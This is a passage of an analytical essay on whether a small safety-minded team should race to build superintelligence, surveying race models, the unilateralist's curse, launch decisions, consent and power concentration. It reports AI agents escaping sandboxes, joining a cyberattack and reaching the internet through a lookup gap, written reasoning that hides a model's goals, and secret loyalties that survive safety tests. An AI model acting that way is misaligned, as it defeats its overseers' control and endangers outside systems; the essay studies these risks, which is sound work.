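Suppose again that a lab leads by 0.2, every team has an enmity of 0.8 and the leader's safety is 0.25. A careful team then enters in second place, 0.1 behind the leader. If it has the same enmity as everyone else, the leader's safety falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%. The entrant's own standards make no difference because it does not win. Such a team is quite likely to have high enmity, since founders often enter because they do not trust anyone else with superintelligence.

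A team that does not mind who succeeds would do no harm in second place. To overtake the leader, it would have to take fewer precautions, which would only make a disaster more likely, so it would not try. If the leader believes this, it has to worry only about its old rival and keeps its safety at 0.25. If it instead assumes that the entrant has an enmity of 0.8, it will cut its safety to 0.125. The entrant is harmless here as long as the leader estimates the entrant's enmity at 0.4 or less. (Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this extends their model.)

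If this team is only 0.1 ahead of a lab that is 0.2 ahead of the next one, it has to reduce its safety to 0.125 to win. If it steps aside by taking every precaution, the lab behind it wins with a safety of 0.25. A team that only wants to avoid disaster should therefore let the lab win. Assuming that the others share the same enmity, it should try to win only if its lead is bigger than the one its nearest rival would have without it. A narrow lead would force the team to behave like its rivals, whereas the case for the careful team assumed that coming first would let it be careful.

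Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and the others think this use of the money is 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to about 0.44. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can then maintain a safety of 0.45 instead of 0.25. If the leader instead announced a plan to shut its rivals down, their enmity would rise. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2. This is a simple mathematical form of Critch's objection to pivotal acts.

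### Would the others believe it?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh try to explain why.

In their model, two firms push a technology forward until each stops for good. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and a disaster is then certain.

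The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. Getting news faster does not always help, because each firm may then be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

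A secretive team such as Safe Superintelligence would have serious trouble convincing rivals of its restraint, because they could not easily tell whether it had stopped development. It would have to let them check, which conflicts with the secrecy it needs to win.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, mostly because the teams in their model can do less with it. Each team chooses its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and one firm stopping can cause its rival to stop too. Today's labs are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they have been racing for years and watch one another constantly. Ideally, each lab could see whether a rival was slowing down without learning how to catch up with it.

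There is a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their rival's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a careful team that pulled ahead would make the labs it passed more likely to take risks. But a laboratory game is only a rough guide to how companies behave, because they have boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

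### Does a greater danger slow the race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a severe catastrophe won't make developers slow down if it would hurt everyone equally, whoever caused it.

In a simplified example, two developers can each deploy an AI that has an 80% chance of being worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, and a 20% chance of making both developers lose 1,000. The first to deploy has an expected loss of 120, and the other has an expected loss of 200. Both would be better off if neither deployed. But a developer who is sure that the other will deploy would rather be first, because that reduces its expected loss by 80. The reduction would still be 80 if each developer stood to lose a million, because both suffer the disaster no matter who deploys first.

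Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. Smaller accidents that served as warnings would not stop the race. Making the developer liable for twice the cost that each player bears would stop it, and so would sharing the prize so that second place is less terrible.

The result depends on strong assumptions: there are only two players, the winner takes almost everything, and each player assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race has begun. In that model, cooperation can be stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. Yudkowsky's premise that someone will build the AI anyway is essentially the assumption that leads to the bad outcome in Tan's model, and each new competitor gives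 the others more reason to believe it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also studied two firms that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm is above it. At low levels of danger, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are both stable, and at high levels only pacing is stable.

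Suppose two equal firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both went at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 5% a year instead, so they do better together by slowing down once racing carries an effective risk of more than 5% a year. This calculation doesn't show whether each firm can trust the other to keep to the slower pace.

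Unlike Tan's players, each of these firms can punish its rival for speeding up by speeding up too, so the danger gives both a reason to hold back. This restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can hide its best system, because it can build a larger lead before the other responds. Labs already hide their best systems to some extent, since their best internal models are ahead of their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider a third firm that arrives after two have begun to restrain each other. A capable newcomer that they could not observe might give both a reason to start racing again.

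### Adding a lab and restraining a lab

Gan gives the most detailed estimate of the effect of an extra competitor. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Adding labs shrinks that share and gives each lab more rivals to take the prize from.

With three labs racing, a lab will accept another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the total danger over the takeoff) by 8.3%, measured as an absolute amount. With two labs it needs 5%, and with four it needs 10.6%. Under a rule that binds every lab, a month is worth waiting for if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25%. The outcomes are very different:

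| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it only to about 4%. The labs also all have equal compute, which no small team would have. The effect of going from three labs to four is therefore closer to an upper limit on the direct harm a team of thirty could do.

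Restraint by a single lab helps, but not much. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their compute used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A careful fourth lab could not lower the risk in the same way, because all three existing labs would still be racing.

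Gan's model also differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model in what winning does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI matters, so a careful winner removes the danger from careless rivals. In Gan's, the winner takes a market, and the other labs' work remains dangerous throughout the takeoff. The 0.3 points in the simple account come entirely from stopping a more dangerous rival. If the careful team's victory would not stop anyone, most of the reason for entering disappears, but entering still does harm by speeding up the others. The case for entering therefore again depends on whether the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage.

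Another of the model's results is an argument against the small team's secrecy. If every lab published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan accepts that real publication would be slower and less complete, and would also help foreign rivals.

### The best case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries should not race, but they first set out the case for racing. That case assumes that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If all four assumptions are true, a country that stays out does not stop the race and only loses it.

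Supporters add, much as Anthropic did in 2023, that safety research may need advanced AI, so slowing down could delay that research. They also want the benefits of aligned AI sooner.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the argument that best fits a careful team. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work. Armstrong's formula supports this, since a larger lead allows more safety. But the leader has to want to use the lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A careful team would have the right intentions, but it would also need the lead, which it is less likely to have.

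### What racing costs

The main harm from racing is to safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research measures how dangerous a system is, which is of little use if competition keeps everyone from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, even if that research needs advanced AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

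Alignment would solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three kinds of catastrophe besides a takeover by a misaligned AI or by the people who control an aligned one. A country could start a war to keep a rival from getting AGI, a series of smaller shocks could make society collapse, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Preventing these would take laws, treaties and new institutions, which AI research can't produce quickly.

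Racing makes openness harder too, because developers hide ideas that rivals might copy, and the public then has less to go on when it debates the risks. It also damages cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that help companies cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
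- A company does not lose much if it cooperates and others don't.
- A company does not gain much by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust between developers is the factor a newcomer influences most. A team that enters because it thinks nobody else is fit to build superintelligence shows the other developers that it does not trust them, and they have little reason to trust it.

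Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their argument in a table of payoffs. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and the arrows show how their arguments change the case for racing:

| | The other country does not race | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| You do not race | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer clearly the best choice. But on the revised numbers, racing is never worse than staying out, and it is still better if the other country races. Their case for holding back therefore depends on a further claim, that doing so makes the rival less likely to race. If the numbers are taken literally, holding back is better only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

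The weakest part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, when applied to a small team, is the claim that holding back could lead rivals to slow down. The United States might persuade China to slow down by slowing down itself, but OpenAI and Google would not slow down just because thirty people had decided not to compete with them. The companies are also racing much more openly than countries were in July 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a real AGI race had not yet begun.

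The case for a country joining the race doesn't apply to a small team. A country with huge resources might gain a decisive advantage by entering, but a small team would most likely finish far behind. And as Mateusz points out in writing about the US and China for the research group Convergence Analysis, finishing ahead of a rival doesn't necessarily leave the winner better off than if there had been no race.

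### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify safety, which is what a careful team cares about most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay. Yudkowsky thought the hard part was that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent AI safe, however slowly they worked. If he was right, a large lead would not be enough, and the important difference between teams would be how well they understood the problem. A team that understood it much better could be safer than its rivals even with a narrow lead, which would weaken the argument for stepping aside.

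The models also fix the number of competitors in advance, so they may underestimate the harm of entering, since one entrant can inspire the next, as has happened repeatedly among AI companies. They may also underestimate the benefit, because in them a team's safety discoveries never spread to its rivals. In the simple account, a discovery that lowered the rivals' risk from 50% to 49% would do more than three times as much good as a 1% chance of winning.

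Some developers have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races in which each developer either always follows safety rules or always ignores them. When all are equally connected and the prize is close, careless behaviour can spread even though everyone would be better off without it. If ignoring the rules makes development 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Careless behaviour spreads much less in this way when a few developers have many connections and most have only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence the whole field by concentrating on a small number of developers. A leading lab that became more careful might have such influence, but thirty unknown people probably would not.

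Askell and colleagues note that AI development could be a permanent contest to stay ahead, with no finish line, and that companies that enter later often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, being first is worth less, and developers have less reason to cut corners to get there first. A careful team would then have little to gain by rushing in, since a single win would not settle the outcome and the team would have to keep up with much richer competitors for years.

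## Could a small team be trusted to decide when to switch the system on?

If a careful team got ahead of everyone else, it would still have to decide whether its system was safe enough to start. It could not settle this by trial and error, because a serious mistake might be impossible to undo. It would also be taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who had never heard of the team, so even if it judged its system correctly, it might have no right to go ahead.

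### Philosophical assumptions that might last forever

In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai (2013) asked how a team could reach the very high standards of proof that Shulman expected of it. Designing a Friendly AI requires assumptions about what is good, what makes someone the same person over time, and how to make decisions. Philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries and have fully solved almost none of them. Dai pointed out that the AI might permanently impose its makers' assumptions on the world, even if they didn't want it to.

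Dai was taking what forecasters call the outside view, judging a project by the record of similar projects rather than by its own details. Yudkowsky had himself recommended this for problems where people are usually too optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble. Dai wanted to know why it did not apply here.

One reader thought the record was misleading, because a philosophical question becomes part of science and drops off the list once somebody answers it. Dai replied that the questions that left philosophy this way were generally ones whose answers a proof or an experiment could confirm, and he did not think the questions behind a Friendly AI were like that. He mentioned Bayesian decision theory, a rule for choosing between uncertain outcomes, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. Both once looked like complete answers, but people later found problems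 with them. He feared that Yudkowsky's team would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly".

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once someone had cleared up the confusion. He thought he could infer little about his own chances from other philosophers' failures, because they worked so differently from him. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had explained free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had spent decades failing at one of the remaining problems.

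This reply is not very good, because a short answer can be extremely hard to find, as Dai noted, and almost anyone with a new approach can say that earlier failures don't count. Yudkowsky had also often said that he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dai had studied his solution and written several posts explaining why he found it unsatisfying. If two people who agreed about so much could not agree on whether this problem was solved, it is hard to see how a team could be sure enough of the answer to build it into an AI.

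### Does anyone have to answer these questions first?

Paul Christiano made a better objection: he doubted that a good outcome required solving hard philosophical problems at all. An AI could pursue whatever people would choose if they thought for longer, or leave its owners in control so they could keep making choices. Its makers would not have to define "control" formally to achieve this, just as people do many other things they cannot define. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

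He asked Dai for a single philosophical problem that people had to solve before building human-level AI. Dai said he could not give one, because each design would have its own. For example, an AI that was supposed to leave people in control would inevitably influence their options and choices, so somebody would have to work out which kinds of influence were acceptable. Dai also expected safety work to lag behind, because each new kind of AI would need new control methods and less careful developers would not wait for those methods.

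Christiano's view fits the AI of 2026 quite well. Companies have built very capable models without agreeing on a theory of ethics, and they can usually retrain a model that behaves badly. But this depends on people still being able to correct the system. Dai's objection seems right for Yudkowsky's original plan, which was to start an AI that soon no one could correct. A team with a more modest system could follow Christiano's approach, but it would have to keep the system correctable while the system improved itself.

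### Problems that the team would not see

Dai returned to the subject in 2025, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. By then he was also worried about what he called "illegible" safety problems, which are real but hard to notice or to explain to the people in charge. He argued that even if alignment turned out to be easy, a small team could not become confident enough of this to justify launching, because it would have to find every hidden problem in time and make each one clear to everyone involved.

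Suppose a design has twenty fatal flaws and the team has a 90% chance of finding each. Its chance of finding all twenty is only about 12%. At 99% for each flaw, the chance is still only 82%. The team also has no way of knowing how many flaws there were, so it cannot tell from a clean set of tests whether any remain.

If the team is as cautious as it claims to be, it will therefore never be confident enough to launch the system, and its work will have been pointless. A team that launches without that confidence is reckless.

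A supporter of the plan could answer that the team should compare launching with the alternatives. Steven Byrnes, replying to Dai, had understood the case for a Friendly AI to be that it was a very bad plan but every other plan was even worse. If so, listing the plan's faults does not refute that case. In 2013 a reader had asked whether a best effort at a Friendly AI would be worse than an unfriendly one or human extinction. Dai thought it could be, because an AI that cared about people in slightly the wrong way might cause enormous suffering, while an indifferent one would have no interest in them.

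The comparison offers a way out of the dilemma, because a team might reasonably launch an imperfect system if a much worse one was about to start elsewhere. But the team's decision would then depend on what it believed about its rival, and it would know far less about the rival's system than its own. It would also have a strong motive to think badly of the rival after working for years to beat it.

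### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had come to a similar conclusion as an outsider. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained in 2012 why he would not recommend the institute. He imagined that it had built a superintelligent AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. If the institute then switched the AI on, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as if the AI were unfriendly.

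His main reason was that complex plans usually fail unless people can try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Here, the formal goals might not match the programmers' intentions, or might match them and still be catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that became apparent only after it had made large changes. He quoted Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and later discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. Cryptographers make these mistakes even after decades of practice, and a Friendly AI team would have had no practice.

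Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for these doubts, so the 90% is best read as a strong intuition. But the institute itself believed that a small error in the AI's goals could be fatal, and if that is right, his point about feedback is hard to rebut.

Karnofsky thought a very intelligent AI would be safer as a "tool" than as an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and then take it. People could use a superintelligent tool to examine and test ideas about Friendliness before they built any agent. He even suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop so that people could look at the result.

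Karnofsky expected AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software did. He was only partly right. The first chatbots were close to his idea of a tool, but the frontier labs now use large numbers of agents, since an AI that does the work is more useful than one that only recommends how to do it. His suggestion of stopping after a fixed number of rounds still makes sense for a small team, but it takes time, and a team with a narrow lead over its rivals has very little to spare.

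Karnofsky also doubted that this organisation was capable of the task. He associated several of its characteristics with ineffective organisations and saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the work. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky gave the institute credit for this honest response. Still, it had been asking people to trust it with the future for over a decade and had not yet convinced a careful reader that its argument was sound.

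### The group that worries least

If several groups can launch, the least worried group will in practice make the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this is a problem even when every group cares only about the common good. When any group can act alone, a single misjudgement is enough, so the action happens more often than it should. The introduction of rabbits to Australia is an example.

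Suppose ten groups each have an unsafe system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one of them launches. To get this down to 5%, each group would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if a launch requires at least two groups to make the same mistake, for example because each needs another's approval.

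| Groups able to launch | Chance that at least one misjudges | Chance that at least two misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. Real AI developers would not, because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use similar models to check their work. If all ten groups relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong or all be right, and the chance of a launch would fall back to 5%. But a second opinion would not help in that case, because the second group would make the same mistake as the first.

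*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. In the same way, a team that is alone in thinking its system is safe should suspect that it has missed something. The problem is worse for AI because many of the people who consider superintelligence most dangerous refuse to build it, so the remaining teams are more optimistic than experts as a whole.

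Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists ways to follow it. A group can discuss the decision with others first, agree with them on a procedure for deciding together, or make it normal to defer to what the others believe or do. A secretive team could defer on its own, by refusing to launch while most experts consider it unsafe. But discussing the decision with others or agreeing on a joint procedure would reveal the project, and the team's lead might depend on keeping it secret.

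Conformity has drawbacks as well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, defends acting alone and observes that people often bring up the curse to stop somebody else from doing something. A world in which everyone needed permission would have far fewer new ideas. But the argument is much weaker for launching a superintelligence than for most inventions, where a mistake does limited damage and others can learn from it.

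### Do developers stop when they should?

Shulman thought a small team would be able to stop if it could not show that its work was safe. No small team has had to make this decision with a powerful system, but OpenAI came close in 2026, when it twice paused some of its training.

The first pause came after thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, in July. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on July 20. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

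OpenAI's safety policy arguably required more than this. In it, the company promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical level of risk until it has specified good enough safeguards. For hacking, that level covers an AI that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Experts told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI might already have passed that level. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra, its next model, might have critical abilities. It kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused but let others continue under stricter security. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the model as popular enough to strain the company's computers. OpenAI may still have kept to the wording of its policy, since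 it decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate.

The second pause came after the new safeguards failed. On September 20 a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

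OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. It also decided never to resume training the model involved and to start again with a better-aligned one. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made in August had been insufficient. Since then OpenAI has moved frontier training off the internet and built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model in September over safety concerns.

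OpenAI deserves some credit for these pauses. It has investors, hundreds of millions of users and a close rival, and it stopped anyway, at what it called great cost. Its new monitoring alone takes about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. So a company can stop despite competition, at least for a few weeks.

But both pauses came after agents had escaped, and each ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own repairs. A team deciding whether to start a superintelligence might get no such warning. Developers with similar systems also judged the danger differently. In August, just after OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This roughly fits the unilateralist's curse, since the less worried company keeps going while the other stops. Anthropic has also admitted that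 its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and in November it delayed its next round of pretraining.

OpenAI's leaders seem to understand the problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

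OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers while the company was still training and testing them. A team with a self-improving AI would therefore have to decide before each round of training whether the system was safe enough. Dai and Karnofsky imagined a team making one decision, to switch on a system it had finished and checked, but thirty people might have to decide dozens of times, often when they were tired and in a hurry.

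### How reliable the methods are now

The labs themselves do not say that they can prove a frontier model safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make each document a "safety case", the kind of detailed argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. But it concedes that AI is harder to analyse rigorously than an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

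In the meantime OpenAI combines several imperfect methods. One is to read what a model writes while it works through a problem, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this written reasoning does not always show the model's real goals, as Fortune (2026) noted in August. Pachocki said OpenAI knew about this and designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI also uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

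In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules). A small team could also invite outside assessors, though each one would be another person who knew the team's secret. The team would probably benefit more than OpenAI does, since it has fewer people of its own to notice mistakes.

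A developer can use methods like these to catch many kinds of bad behaviour in today's models. But the methods give no strong reason to believe that a much more intelligent system would be safe, and a small team would have to show that it was safe before launching it.

### The power the winners would hold

Even if the team somehow knew its system was safe, its members would have more power than any group in history, and they might have to keep it for a long time. In his 2017 document on what a good AI project would need, Yudkowsky assumed that the first usable system would be a limited one that followed its operators' instructions. It could not defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone else from building one. They would have to watch other AI projects so closely that it would be simpler and safer to do any further work on their own system.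 They could therefore veto every later use of superhuman AI, including efforts to enhance human intelligence or build a better AI.

Yudkowsky therefore set high standards for those people. Everyone on the governing board would have to understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not even object if the technical leaders had prepared a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. The people in charge would be committed to something like humanity's considered wishes in the long run. In the short run, their first priority would be to avoid destroying humanity, and they would hold back from many things that seemed to them like good ideas.

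He was suspicious of democratic control. He imagined a future in which 99.9% of all thinking beings had no civil rights because somebody on Earth had decided, or voted, that digital copies of people were not real people. He thought an appeal to democracy was self-defeating if it left nearly everyone unable to vote. This is a real problem with letting today's voters decide the whole future, but it is a weak argument for leaving the decision to a small team, which would exclude both those future beings and nearly everyone alive today.

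Even a well-chosen team might not stay good. An obedient AI would constantly tempt its operators, because they could easily use it to get their way in any disagreement with the outside world. They might first stop a dangerous rival, then a government that tried to interfere, and later start correcting policies they considered harmful. They could sincerely believe that each step was for the common good. Members might also fall out with one another, and whoever controlled the passwords would win the dispute.

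In April 2025 three researchers at Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published a study of this danger called *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and those others can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
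- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives safety tests, and other organisations might then install them.
- A few people could have sole access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

The third describes a victorious small team almost exactly. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several parties that can monitor one another. A small team could adopt some of this internally by training its AI to refuse to help anyone take power, recording every instruction, and requiring several members to approve the important ones. But the same few people could retrain the AI and edit the records. Sharing the system with outsiders would be a much stronger safeguard, but the team would have to give up the exclusive lead it had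 worked for.

### Would humanity's own wishes solve the problem?

The Singularity Institute's early answer was that nobody would hold this power, because the AI would follow humanity's considered wishes and not its programmers' orders. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard, who worked on AI at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that this could work. He pointed out that the AI would have to predict a range of possible futures, and that people's wishes might not converge on one answer across all of them.

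As Hibbard understood the proposal, the AI would then decline to create superintelligent minds, but this would not prevent another group from creating them with a different method. He also objected that the institute was telling people to ignore the politics of who designs AI, which in effect meant leaving the design to the institute.

Hibbard also objected that the proposal did not say what goals would guide the AI's development until it was capable enough to work out what humanity wants. The programmers would presumably have to choose those goals, so their own values could matter a great deal after all. He preferred a continuing exchange between the AI and people to a single calculation of their final wishes.

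Hibbard's own alternative was an AI that learned to make people happy over the long term. The institute had objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard thought this was silly, because an AI that could not tell people from dolls would be less intelligent than an ordinary human. His reply answers only part of the objection, since an AI might know the difference and still have learned to care about the faces. Neither side had a proposal that a team could safely have built.

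Even a perfect version would raise a question about consent, because people would get what an AI had calculated they would want after much thought, without anyone having asked them whether they wanted to live that way. The team would also have to decide how the AI should model people becoming wiser, and whose wishes to count. Dai did not trust a small team to make philosophical choices of this sort.

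### Public consent

Most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, with this decision if they had known about it. Dai concluded in 2025 that MIRI could have carried out its plan only by breaking widely accepted ethical rules. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help, and MIRI would likewise have needed permission from everyone on Earth.

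He compared his argument to the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to create modern AI, signed it.

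The two conditions deal with different failures. A scientific consensus would make a disaster caused by one overconfident group less likely, and it would draw on far more criticism than thirty people could give one another. Public support is about who has the right to take the risk. A team could in principle have a perfectly safe design and still lack public support, for instance if most people did not want a superintelligence.

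OpenAI now accepts in principle that a developer should not make this decision entirely alone. In September 2026 it said it would push for international standards on when and how AI development should slow down or stop, which is much weaker than a ban.

Byrnes doubts that a more legitimate project would do better. He imagines a large international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. Its procedures might be more ethical, but he expects it would also invent its own answers to moral questions, overlook hidden safety problems and put a few key people in a position to grab power. It would probably also expose the world to a risk that most people did not want. If it waited for everybody to agree, someone else would build the AI first. He thinks the outcome would probably be much worse than if MIRI had built it in 2010.

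His reply is strong if superintelligence is coming soon whatever anyone does. But it suggests only that nobody else would have a better right to decide than a small team, not that the team has any right to. Outsiders can inspect a public laboratory, argue with its scientists and vote out the governments that pay for it, but they can do none of this to a secret team, and might learn that it existed only after it had switched the system on.

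## What could the group do instead of racing?

A supporter of the small-team plan can accept most of the objections to it and still want to go ahead, because every other plan may be worse. Steven Byrnes therefore asked Wei Dai, who had listed the plan's faults, which alternative he preferred, so that people could compare the two.

Byrnes wrote that if the alternative is for nobody to build superintelligence, the argument is about whether that is feasible. He believed Yudkowsky now hopes to gain at most another decade or two, after which the world would need another plan. A group of thirty could try to gain that time through national laws or an international halt. It could also try to make the existing developers safer, or follow Dai's suggestion and help raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence.

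### Yudkowsky's challenge

Bill Hibbard complained in May 2003 that the Singularity Institute was ignoring politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he expected individual researchers to have the key ideas, but thought the most powerful AI would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by companies and governments. He expected companies to build it for profit and governments to build it for political and military power. He thought only a regulator backed by a strong public movement could make them serve everyone else.

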